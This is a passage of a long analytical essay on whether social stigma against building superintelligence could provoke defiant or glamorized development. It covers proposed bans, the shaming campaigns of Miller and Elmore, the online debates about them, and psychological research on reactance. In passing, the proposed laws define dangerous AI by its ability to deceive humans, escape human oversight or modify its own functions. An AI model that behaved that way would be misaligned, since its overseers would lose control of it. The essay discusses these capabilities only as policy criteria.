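# Could a Stigma Against Superintelligence Provoke Defiant or Glamorized Development?

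## What a taboo on superintelligence would be, and how it could backfire

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Many scientists, politicians and campaigners want governments to forbid it, mostly because they think people could not control such a system and might not survive it. Some also want the work to be seen as shameful, so that able people would be embarrassed to do it and investors would be embarrassed to fund it. But shaming could instead encourage the work by making it look daring or important, giving its defenders a cause, or winning them money and political support.

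### Law, norm, stigma, taboo

The word "superintelligence" has no settled legal meaning. Most definitions compare the system with people, as the one above does. ControlAI, a British campaign group, instead helped a Member of Parliament draft a definition based on danger. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The two approaches can give different results, because a system that outdoes everyone at mathematics and law might still obey its operators, while a much narrower system that is good at hacking might not. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This third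 usage includes ordinary chatbots, which nobody is proposing to make taboo.

A law is a rule that the state enforces, whether or not other people disapprove of breaking it. A driver who breaks the speed limit, for example, can be fined. A norm is a rule that people expect one another to follow, such as waiting one's turn in a queue. Stigma is social disapproval that attaches to an activity and spreads to the people who do it, fund it or supply it. Someone who despises payday lending will probably think less of the lender, and somewhat less of the bank that funds the lender. A taboo is a prohibition so widely accepted that breaking it, or even proposing to, is shameful. Cannibalism is an obvious example, since merely suggesting it would damage a person's reputation. Laws and taboos don't always coincide, since people openly admit to speeding even though it is illegal.

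By this standard there is no taboo on superintelligence. Meta has a division called Superintelligence Labs, and its head, Alexandr Wang, announced in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that Wang also warned that humanity could lose control of it and urged the industry to leave its "default path". The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop. Evidently an executive can publicly express fear of superintelligence and keep building it without much embarrassment. There is, however, a campaign to prohibit it by law, and perhaps the beginnings of a stigma.

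### The attempts at prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists an unusual mix of first signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry.

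A conditional prohibition is quite different from a taboo, because people do not normally state the conditions under which they would drop a taboo. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Statement's one sentence also contains no criticism of the people working on superintelligence.

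The institute published a national US poll alongside it, in which 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The poll doesn't establish the conclusion that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, drew from it, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The other 95% may include people who want the country to race under rules and people who have no opinion. The 64% figure is more relevant, but it measures support for a rule. A taboo would need nearly everyone to think worse of a cousin who took a job at OpenAI, and the poll doesn't show how many of those respondents would.

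The most developed attempt at a law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on September 3, 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the introduction. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which a court might have applied to products already on sale. Their release at introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that "exceeds" humans across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering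 humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The House bill would permanently ban superintelligence and place a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI. It generally defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had safety rules in place, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call.

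Under the bill, individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison is already an attempt at stigma, because it likens AI engineers to people who build nuclear weapons illegally.

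Neither bill has become law. In early December 2026 the Senate version was before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. When Sanders introduced his bill, the Los Angeles Times gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, as Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, which presumably improved the odds. On December 2 Sanders again demanded a ban on the Senate floor. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to start again in January 2027, and Trump, who opposes such controls, could still veto a new bill. Even some allies have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the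 sponsors' seriousness but asked for "a more measured approach".

A British counterpart is even weaker. ControlAI drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 without government backing. Such bills very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### How a taboo would deter

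The deterrent effect of a stigma or taboo is the amount of people, money and computing power it keeps out of superintelligence development. Supporters of stigma, including the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, hope to achieve this without waiting for a law.

A taboo would work most directly by lowering the social standing of people who build superintelligence. Most people who can do this work at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) could earn a good living elsewhere. A modest loss of reputation might therefore lead them to choose other work, especially students who don't yet have a career or shares that depend on it. It should matter less to someone whose friends all work at the same company.

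Disapproval can also make people expect a law. If there is a probability *p* that a statute will dissolve a company and wipe out its shares, the expected value of a stake falls by the fraction *p*. An investor who hopes to multiply his money tenfold will hardly notice a 5% reduction, but he would notice 50%. Fear of a future law therefore deters investors only to the extent that they think the law is likely, and a campaign that looks hopeless gives them little to fear. Even a small chance of prison, however, may weigh heavily on a researcher.

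Under a taboo, colleagues would also refuse to collaborate and suppliers would refuse to sell. Some colleagues already disapprove openly. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both publicly supported the Sanders-Casar bill, the Los Angeles Times reported. But both did so as current employees, condemning the goal without withdrawing their labour from companies that pursue it.

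Suppliers' refusals are harder to interpret, because some suppliers refuse for reasons unrelated to a stigma. In November 2026, American communities voted on dozens of measures about data centres. Landes counts about 33 restrictive measures that passed, out of roughly 45 on the ballot. Sanders claimed the figure was 46 communities out of 47, according to the Hindustan Times article *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. On either count, developers lose building sites. But the voters' main complaints were about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the votes are poor evidence of a stigma on superintelligence.

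### Four routes to backlash

A backlash is any response to a stigma that increases support for the stigmatized activity or the effort people put into it. It could arise in at least four ways, which are worth separating because evidence for one may be evidence against another.

Psychological reactance is the urge to regain a freedom that a person feels someone is threatening or taking away. For example, a doctoral student who is undecided about a job at a frontier developer might accept it after her supervisor tells her that no decent person would. Reactance should be strongest among people who thought the job was open to them and heard the criticism as an order. Most of the public should feel very little, because they never had the option of training a large model. Psychologists have tested the general effect in many experiments. If researchers who face heavy disapproval turned out to be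 no keener to work on superintelligence than colleagues who face none, that would be evidence against the idea that a taboo would backfire through reactance.

People can also read a prohibition as a sign that the banned thing is valuable. A defence ministry that had ignored superintelligence might learn from a foreign law that such a system could overthrow a government, and ask the treasury for money. Its officials need not feel defiant or even be subject to the ban. This effect should therefore appear among outsiders, especially ill-informed ones, whereas companies already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI would learn little from a ban. The stated reason for the ban should also matter, because campaigners attract more interest in a technology by calling it all-powerful than by calling it shoddy. If outside interest did not rise after a prominent prohibition, or had been rising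 just as fast beforehand, the signal would have had no effect.

Reactance and inference can both produce a forbidden-fruit effect, where restricting something makes it more attractive. An experiment that measures only attractiveness will not show which one caused the effect. Glamorization is narrower and means that an activity gains prestige because people see it as dangerous, powerful or forbidden.

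A counter-identity is a group identity whose members take pride in what others condemn them for, as when programmers put a slogan for faster AI in their online profiles because safety campaigners find it offensive. The obvious candidate is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the best-known form of the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. If a stigma can backfire this way, outside condemnation should raise a member's standing within the group, and the group should outlast the quarrel that provoked it. The timing also needs checking, because a group that existed before anyone tried to shame its members cannot owe its existence to the shaming, though it may owe some of its growth to it. The stigma is working if members hide the label once they start to lose jobs or friends over it.

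Organized political opposition can grow even if nobody wants superintelligence more than before. A company that a bill would dissolve pays for the campaigns of legislators who will vote against it. Such spending is likely to come from those with most to lose, and to grow as a law becomes plausible. Opinion might also divide by party, though so far it has done so only partly. Bannon and Rice signed the same Statement, and Sanders and Bannon have found common cause against data centres, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

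For the political route, it is hard to tell how much opposition the stigma added, because companies also lobby against ordinary regulation. Only the extra opposition that shaming provokes counts as backlash. Trump, for example, would probably have opposed a ban even if its supporters had spoken politely of the builders, since he has also resisted oversight that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were requesting. His statement to the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI is therefore weak evidence of backlash, though it sounds like defiance of the campaigners. If developers spent as much against mild rules as against shaming campaigns, or if politicians began to return developers' donations, that would count against this route.

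### Two meanings of "backfires"

A backlash against a taboo could make superintelligence more popular without leading more people to build it. Training a frontier model takes rare skills, many chips and a lot of money, and most people who are annoyed by a taboo have none of these. The main exception is politics, because people who will never train a model can still elect a government that subsidises those who do. A taboo could also provoke development that wouldn't show up in opinion polls, such as a secret programme that a state starts in response to a foreign ban.

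"Backfires" is also ambiguous. In the weaker sense, a taboo backfires if the backlash reduces its deterrent effect. In the stronger sense, it backfires if it produces more development than there would be without it. Suppose that 1,000 researchers would work on superintelligence if nobody disapproved. If a taboo keeps 300 of them away but 100 others join out of defiance or fascination, the total falls to 800. The backlash has weakened the deterrent by a third, but the taboo has still cut the workforce by a fifth. If 400 people had joined instead, the total would have been 1,100, and the taboo would have backfired in the stronger sense.

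If *N* is the effort without a taboo, *d* the effort that the taboo deters and *b* the effort that the backlash adds, the total effort under the taboo is *N* − *d* + *b*. Any *b* above zero weakens the deterrent, but the taboo increases development only if *b* is larger than *d*. Counting people is a crude measure of effort, since one determined government or billionaire could outweigh several hundred reluctant graduates, but the same comparison works in dollars or chips. Defiant recruits are evidence that *b* is above zero. To show that the taboo did more harm than good, a critic also needs an estimate of *d*, which is harder to get because people who quietly chose another career leave few traces.

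## The argument over shaming people who build advanced AI

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a stigma against AI in a detailed 2023 essay for a contest on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI usually means AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Miller thought forecasters worried too much about technical difficulty and assumed that money and talent would keep coming. He expected the public to turn on the industry as AI took white-collar jobs, produced repellent pornography and helped people commit violence, with fear of extinction adding to the anger. He declined to say then whether this would be good, but by 2025 he was urging people to bring it about.

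### Miller's four chokepoints

Miller expected the stigma to spread by association. He imagined AI researchers whose parents disown them, whose spouses divorce them and whose landlords turn them away. Most could escape the stigma by moving to cybersecurity, gaming or cryptocurrency, where they would still earn well. Investors would leave too, because ethical funds would treat AI like tobacco or gambling and rich families wouldn't want to finance something that might kill their grandchildren. If the stigma spread to a parent company such as Microsoft or Google, its managers might have to sell or close the AI business to rescue the share price. Chip makers, cloud providers, banks and lawyers would drop AI companies to protect their own reputations.

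The remaining chokepoint is the law. Miller thinks governments find it easier to ban what the public already finds repugnant, citing chemical weapons and human cloning. He also thinks a ban needs stigma to work, because friends and relatives would have to report secret projects. In 2025 he added that police and soldiers wouldn't use force against developers unless they thought the ban was righteous. This last claim seems too strong. Officials enforce parking restrictions without moral horror, although much less money is usually at stake. Stigma would probably help more against a hidden project, which somebody has to report, than against a company with a visible data centre.

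Miller expected AI researchers to give way quickly because they are used to admiration and have hardly any experience of public hatred. He contrasted them with researchers on behaviour genetics, intelligence and sex differences, who, he wrote, have become "self-selected for orneriness, disagreeableness, intellectual courage, emotional stability, and self-sufficiency" after decades of hostility.

This concession weakens Miller's case in the long run. If he is right, shaming works best at the start. Once the sensitive people have left, those who remain don't mind the stigma, and they do the hiring. Further condemnation would deter few of them, and their shared contempt for outsiders' opinions could help them form a counter-identity. But Miller also believes that stigma crushed the fields he lists, including his own, evolutionary psychology, so a field of thick-skinned people may still be small.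 He did not say how many researchers these fields lost, so it is hard to know how far AI would shrink before shaming lost most of its effect.

### Pornography, cybercrime and the cost of a model

Micah Zoltu, who debated the essay with Miller online, thought the plan needed an implausible degree of agreement. He argued that a stigma would have to be about as strong as the one on incest, which hardly anyone will even discuss, to hinder AI. Cryptocurrency, Covid-19 and the gene-editing technique CRISPR had all provoked outrage, he said, and large communities had ignored it. His main example was pornography, a mildly disreputable industry that makes a lot of money and employs many talented people.

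Miller replied that pornography is cheap to make. A producer needs a couple of performers, a crew of two or three, a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment and a rented house for the day. An AI developer needs tens of millions of dollars, skilled staff, cloud computing and premises, and stigma can make each of these harder to get. Zoltu answered with PornHub, which he believed had about 150 employees, half of them software engineers. He thought a company of that size could build AGI. He also gave its revenue as $100 billion a year, a figure from an AI search tool that is surely far too high. Miller pointed out that PornHub mostly hosts other people's videos and spends roughly nothing on making its own, whereas Netflix spent about $17 billion on original content in 2022.

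Miller is more convincing about costs, and his figure of tens of millions now looks far too low. A project that needs billions can't rely on a handful of backers who don't care about stigma. But a company that can raise billions can also offer a hesitant engineer far more than a games studio would. People also keep paying for pornography despite their embarrassment, and customers like these could sustain an AI company long after respectable investors had left.

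A participant whom Miller addressed as Jason suggested cybercrime as an example, which takes more skill than pornography, carries more stigma, and flourishes where governments tolerate it. Miller called it a good example. It is a harder case for his argument than pornography, because a government can supply the money, chips and respectable job title that a stigma takes away.

Zoltu's threshold is too high if the aim is only to slow development. A stigma that a third of engineers took seriously would still shrink the pool of recruits. How much that matters depends on who replaces the engineers who withdraw. A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* argued that there is "a hard limit" to what individual withdrawal can achieve, because many people see no risk in AI and nobody will dissuade them. The longer the delay lasts, the more these people also benefit from cheaper computing. If they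 are nearly as good as the engineers they replace, the stigma would slow development much less than if nobody replaced those engineers.

Zoltu also worried that under a stigma, "people who are OK working in the dark" would decide what gets built. This fits with Miller's remark about self-selection. A taboo could reduce the number of people building superintelligence without making the work safer, if those who remained were less scrupulous.

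### Condemning the work or the worker

In 2025 the argument moved to LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who fear AI. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, had urged such people to state their beliefs plainly, because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of an opinion. Miller replied that they should also speak plainly about the people responsible. He argued that campaigners seem insincere if they say companies are endangering everyone's children but won't denounce the employees. He wanted them to treat the industry's leaders, staff, investors and defenders as traitors to the species, including those who work on safety. After some months of ostracism, he said, these people could redeem themselves by blowing the whistle and joining the campaign. In another exchange he exempted makers of narrow tools such as self-driving cars, and reserved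 the stigma for people trying to build "a Sand God".

One commenter was happy to tell an AI researcher "The work you're doing is evil" but not to call the researcher evil, which he argued would make it harder for that person to change his mind gradually. He cited a Talmudic story in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some local hooligans, and his wife Berurya tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. Another participant, whom Miller addressed as Ben, had protested outside AI companies and welcomed a stigma on working there. But he thought that many employees were doing something terrible that they wouldn't have done in other circumstances, and that nobody can simply say "oops" after wrongly getting a person ostracized.

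Miller was unmoved, because he thought a decade of polite conversation between AI developers and their critics had failed and campaigners should polarize the issue while they still had leverage. He also thought pay made employees personally guilty, since the heads of the big companies were "buying people's souls" with salaries large enough to make them ignore their qualms.

The distinction between condemning acts and condemning people matters for deterrence. An engineer who is told that her job is wrong can clear her name by resigning, but resigning gains her much less if she is told that she is rotten. Miller partly concedes this by offering redemption and making forgiveness depend on what people do next. But the distinction may be clearer to the critic than to the person being criticized. Most people who are told that their life's work is an atrocity will take it personally, however carefully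 the critic phrases it.

A commenter called Drake, whom Miller described as an industry insider, thought it took a worse person to work for a tobacco company than for an AI company, even if AI could do more harm. Miller said this only seemed true because campaigners had spent decades stigmatizing tobacco. He noted that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. Miller may be right about where the intuition comes from, but his figure for superintelligence, unlike the one for tobacco, is a forecast, and many AI employees reject it. Shaming them therefore also requires winning an argument about the future.

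### The moral duel

A commenter whom Miller addressed as Knight thought this was the wrong time to shame AI developers. He argued that an accusation of evil starts a "moral-duel" in which onlookers must think badly of either the accused or the accuser. A campaigner might, for example, tell a dinner party that one of the guests, an OpenAI engineer, is evil. If nine guests in ten already think that building superintelligence is wrong, the accusation will hurt the engineer. If only one in a hundred does, the others will probably decide that the campaigner is a crank and be less receptive to her next argument. Knight thought militant vegans had made this mistake in countries where nearly everyone eats meat, whereas disapproval does seem to deter meat-eaters in mostly vegetarian parts of India. On this view, a small movement should use its credibility to persuade people instead.

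Miller conceded that a tiny minority can harm itself this way, but denied that his side was one. Polls found that most people already worried about AI. They didn't know how many others agreed, and he thought they would be more willing to condemn the industry once they did. Knight himself had quoted a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed. Miller said he was "extremely confused" about how his movement could be both a majority and a tiny minority.

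The majority in the survey probably agrees about something other than whether building AI is shameful. The survey's statement came from a 2023 declaration that, by Miller's account, the chief executives of almost all leading AI companies had signed, so a person can evidently endorse it and go on building AI. Neither that survey nor the poll that accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence measures stigma. Shaming also depends on what the people around the target think. If 60% of the country disapproved of an engineer's job but only 5% of her friends did, her friends would usually side with her against someone who tried to shame her.

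Knight raised a further objection that Miller's polls don't address. People who are unsure whether a danger is real tend to follow experts. On smoking, they followed doctors, most of whom didn't work for cigarette companies. On AI, the experts include many of the scientists and executives whom Miller wants to disgrace, so a campaign that destroyed their reputations would also discredit the people whose warnings could help it most.

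Knight suggested shaming only the chief executives, who have less public sympathy than their staff. He noted that the suffragette Constance Lytton had similarly praised individual policemen and prison guards while blaming their leaders. Shaming only the executives would be safer but weaker, because they are the least likely to resign, while their employees could easily work elsewhere.

### Testimony from a target

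Boaz Barak is a computer science professor at Harvard who also works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. He joined the thread, identified himself as one of the people Miller's stigma was supposed to deter, and wrote, "I doubt this tactic will be effective." He added that the thread "does not motivate me to interact with the people holding such positions". He compared Miller's approach to that of the animal-rights group PETA, which he also thought had not been very effective, and said that radicals often delay the causes they support.

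Much of Barak's anger was about a comparison to Adolf Eichmann, a chief organizer of the Holocaust. Other commenters had begun debating whether Eichmann was an evil man or a banal careerist, and one hinted that the careerism sounded familiar. Barak, who lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, called the comparison disgusting. In an earlier version of his comment, as another participant quoted it, he said he would consider ostracism by people who made such comparisons "a nice bonus". He later edited the comment to remove the sarcasm.

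Barak's reaction shows that condemnation can make a target less willing to talk to his critics. It doesn't show reactance, because he never said he now found superintelligence more attractive or would work harder on it. It's also unclear from his comments how he would have responded to Miller's proposal without the talk of Eichmann. He may have been right that his critics' tactic was useless, but he had an obvious motive to tell them so.

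Barak is also an unusual target. He said he had gone to OpenAI because he took the risks seriously, so he already had an answer to anyone who called the job immoral. A student with two job offers might have no such answer, and if the thread put her off taking one of them, she would have had little reason to say so there. Barak stayed at OpenAI, and his LessWrong profile, which links to a blog post he wrote in August 2026, still lists it as his employer. The profile also shows him amicably discussing alignment with another user, so he doesn't seem to have given up on the site.

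### Naming individuals

Miller mostly condemned a whole profession, but Holly Elmore names individuals, including some with a reputation for caring about safety. According to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her, she founded PauseAI US in 2023 or 2024. The group campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier development. In 2026 she told Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she had called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith "a sellout" for joining Anthropic, arguing that nobody could work there and be serious about safety. She also described Amanda Askell, another Anthropic employee, as egocentric and hubristic. Carlsmith could reverse the decision Elmore criticized, but Askell could do little to answer a criticism of her character.

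Carlsmith had published an explanation when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its AI model, Claude. It included his views on whether people who worry about AI should work at frontier companies. Most people don't publish a justification when they change jobs, so he may already have felt some disapproval in his circle. If so, it led him to explain himself but didn't stop him from taking the job.

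The international group PauseAI publicly cut its ties with Elmore's organization in 2026. In the online discussion of the split, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026), a commenter quoted an earlier post in which she had defended her approach: "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." According to another commenter, she thinks that the situation is an emergency, that people find polite criticism too easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public call-outs bring in donations and volunteers. The last of these may well be true, but support from donors and volunteers doesn't show that any engineer has reconsidered.

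She also claimed there is no right way to deliver the criticism, because "the reason they don't want to hear it is that they are doing wrong". This protects her view from any evidence Barak or people like him could provide, because if anger proves guilt, it can never show that the tactic has failed. Some targets are surely angry because the criticism is accurate, and others because it is unfair. One man she attacked online said she had taken a joke literally and had compared him to a defender of slavery, although another reader had also taken the joke literally.

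Shapira partly defended Elmore. He observed that the term "AI researcher" now suggests the technological and academic elite, and he thought it should bring to mind the word "reckless". In his view, someone has to say so first, and Elmore's harshness makes it easier for others to follow. But he thought she sometimes judged people's characters on a hunch. PauseAI went much further in its own statement, ruling out attacks on character altogether. Several commenters found this absurd, since people have to judge one another's character to know whom to trust.

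The best objection to Elmore is that she leaves her targets no way out. She has raised the prospect of trials for AI developers, modelled on the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, if a disaster turns the public against them. A commenter in the same discussion replied that opponents fight hardest when they have no line of retreat. An engineer who expects a pause to lead to her prosecution has a strong reason to prevent the pause, and resigning won't help if the charge concerns work she has already done. She might reasonably stay with the company that pays for her lawyers. Another commenter answered that a fair trial is an orderly way out, but defendants seem unlikely to see it that way. The US Constitution also forbids punishing people under criminal laws passed after the act, so much of the threat may be empty. The prison terms in the Sanders-Casar bill are better designed as a deterrent,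 because an engineer could avoid them by stopping when the law took effect. Elmore could partly fix her proposal by adding an amnesty for anyone who quits before a fixed date.

Naming people may also expose them to violence. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that both campaign groups condemned the attack and denied that the suspect, a 20-year-old man, had ever been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). This doesn't establish that any campaigner's words prompted the attack. Altman was famous enough to attract a violent stranger without any attention from Elmore, but a junior researcher wouldn't be unless a campaigner publicized their name.

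Miller had ruled out violence in 2023, partly because activists would lose their moral advantage by using it. He said the movement would need "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to halt AI for decades without getting anyone hurt. But nobody can control how much stigma a campaign creates, and one of his supporters replied that getting the amount right wasn't really feasible and that campaigners should continue anyway.

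### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Elmore and Barak disagree partly about ethics, including whether it is wrong to have friends at Anthropic, and no experiment can settle that. But they also make opposite predictions about how condemnation affects the people it targets. Barak expects it to drive them away from their critics, while Elmore expects it to make some of them reconsider. A researcher could test this by following employees whom campaigners have named and comparing how many resign with the number among unnamed colleagues in similar jobs. This would be better evidence than either side's opinion, though imperfect, because campaigners choose targets who are unusually prominent or committed.

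Zoltu and Miller disagree about whether a partial stigma has any effect. Studies of pay and investment can check whether moderately disreputable industries have to pay more than others for the same worker or loan, as Miller's view implies, or hire and borrow about as easily, as Zoltu's implies. The moral-duel objection depends on how many people already condemn the builders. Researchers could ask people whether they would think less of a relative who joined a frontier developer. They should also ask computer science students, whose good opinion a new recruit is more likely to care about.

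Shaming AI researchers can also affect how everyone else views regulation. Some scholars of social movements believe in a radical flank effect, in which extremists help moderates by making them look reasonable. A commenter in the PauseAI discussion cited a rough consensus for it but admitted he hadn't dug into the research. Barak believes that radicals usually hold their causes back. An experimenter could show some people a harsh attack on AI researchers followed by a moderate appeal for regulation, show others only the appeal, and compare their support for regulation. If the attack reduced support, Elmore would be making a law harder to pass, even if she also scared a few engineers into changing jobs.

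## Experiments on whether forbidding a thing makes people want it

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how people respond to pressure, mostly using records, films, food and traffic rules. No participant's career was at stake, but experimenters, unlike campaigners, can forbid something to one random group, leave another group alone, and see which group wants it more.

### Brehm's theory of reactance

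The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of psychological reactance in 1966. According to the theory, a person can feel reactance only if she believes she is free to do something and then something threatens that freedom. The threat could be a law, a locked door or another person's insistence. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of appeals to Swiss residents to cut their carbon emissions, treats attempted persuasion as such a threat. Reactance is the unpleasant arousal that the threat produces. It motivates the person to get the freedom back, and she then tries to do so.

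The most direct way to regain a lost freedom is to do the forbidden thing. If that is impossible or the consequences are too severe, a person may want it more, argue against the restriction, disparage whoever imposed it, or become aggressive. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* lists all of these as known reactions. They have very different consequences for a taboo on superintelligence. An engineer who answers his critics by training a larger model adds to *b*, the effort that the backlash contributes, while one who only calls them fanatics adds nothing to it.

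*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an early experiment in which Brehm and three colleagues let people choose a record as a gift, then told some of them that one record was unavailable. These people rated the missing record as much more desirable, even though it hadn't changed and nobody had praised it.

According to the theory, reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person, when she was surer of having it, when the threat to it is more severe, and when more of her other freedoms seem to be at risk. Suppose a campaigner tells two doctoral students not to join a frontier developer. One has wanted to build large models since she was sixteen and already has an offer. The other would be about as happy designing medical software. The first should feel much more reactance, and more still if she suspects the campaigner will object to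 her next job too.

### Anger and counter-arguing

Brehm thought that researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects, according to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*. This made the theory hard to test. If people want a record more after losing it, they may be reacting against the loss or may have concluded that other people had taken the best one. Some researchers treated reactance as a kind of thought, which they could measure by counting a person's objections to a message. Others treated it as an emotion.

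In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen proposed that reactance consists of both anger and negative thoughts. They ran two parallel studies, one with a message promoting flossing and the other with a message urging students to drink less. They combined each student's anger and negative thoughts into one score. This score fully mediated the effects of a threatening message and a rebellious temperament on attitudes and intentions, meaning that neither helped predict them once the score was known. Rains (2013) then pooled 20 studies and found that the combined measure fitted better than models with a single process, as *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports.

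*Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a typical questionnaire. It measured perceived threat by asking viewers whether the message "tried to make a decision for me" or "tried to pressure me". Other questions asked whether they felt irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry, and whether their thoughts had been mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. The reactance score is the average of the anger and thought items.

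But a high score doesn't prove that a person is defending a freedom, because a message that insults people or argues badly also makes them angry and critical. Barak would probably have scored high after reading the comments about Eichmann, though he didn't complain that anyone was trying to stop him from working at OpenAI. To show that shaming causes reactance in Brehm's sense, a researcher would also need to find that the target felt his freedom was threatened and, ideally, that he now wanted the job more.

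### How large the effect is

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools results from 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. About a third of its results compare language that strongly threatens people's freedom ("you must stop") with milder language on the same subject ("you might consider stopping"). The stronger language increased reactance, with a correlation of 0.20 overall, 0.21 for anger alone, and 0.17 for negative thoughts.

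These effects are real but small. With a correlation of 0.20, a person who reads the forceful version will show more reactance than a person who reads the mild one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. Many people hardly mind being ordered about, and many others resent even a polite suggestion.

The effect on persuasion is probably smaller still. In the same meta-analysis, persuasion had a correlation of −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with negative thoughts. If forceful wording reduces persuasion only by causing anger, a rough estimate of the total effect is 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05. A reader of the forceful version would then be less persuaded than a reader of the other version about 53% of the time. Negative thoughts might add another percentage point or two. This calculation leaves out any benefit of forcefulness. Miller thinks harsh words convince people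 that the speaker is serious.

Testing for a backlash also requires comparing a forceful message with no message, not just with a gentle one. A forceful message could persuade fewer people than a gentle one and still persuade more than silence would. If 10% of students gave up on AI jobs after a harsh lecture, 15% after a kind one and 5% after none, harshness would have been a mistake, but the lecture wouldn't have backfired.

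Rode et al. (2022) made the more relevant comparison in a meta-analysis of 20 experiments with 19,200 participants, some of whom read that scientists agree about climate change while others were in a control condition. The messages moved attitudes slightly in the intended direction, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Political affiliation made no significant difference to the effect, and Rode et al. found little evidence that the messages backfired, although they allow that some conservatives may resist.

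This is encouraging for campaigners who want to tell the public that many scientists fear superintelligence. It is much less informative about shaming, because "most scientists agree" doesn't forbid anything or accuse the reader of wrongdoing. Few of the participants can have owned an oil company, so it is also less informative about how people react when their own business is stigmatized.

### Forbidden fruit and tainted fruit

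Warning labels are a little closer to a taboo, because they mark a product as something people should perhaps avoid. Psychologists have proposed two rival theories of their effect: the forbidden-fruit theory, that a warning makes a product more attractive by challenging people's freedom to use it, and the tainted-fruit theory, that a warning makes it less attractive because people believe it could harm them.

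In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested both theories on violent television. College students read one-paragraph descriptions of made-up films, some with a warning label. Wren summarizes the three experiments in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. In the first, warnings increased interest in the violent films, especially when they came from an authority, the US Surgeon General. In the second, the labelled films appealed particularly to students who scored high on a scale of reactance, with items such as whether being given an order often made them do the opposite.

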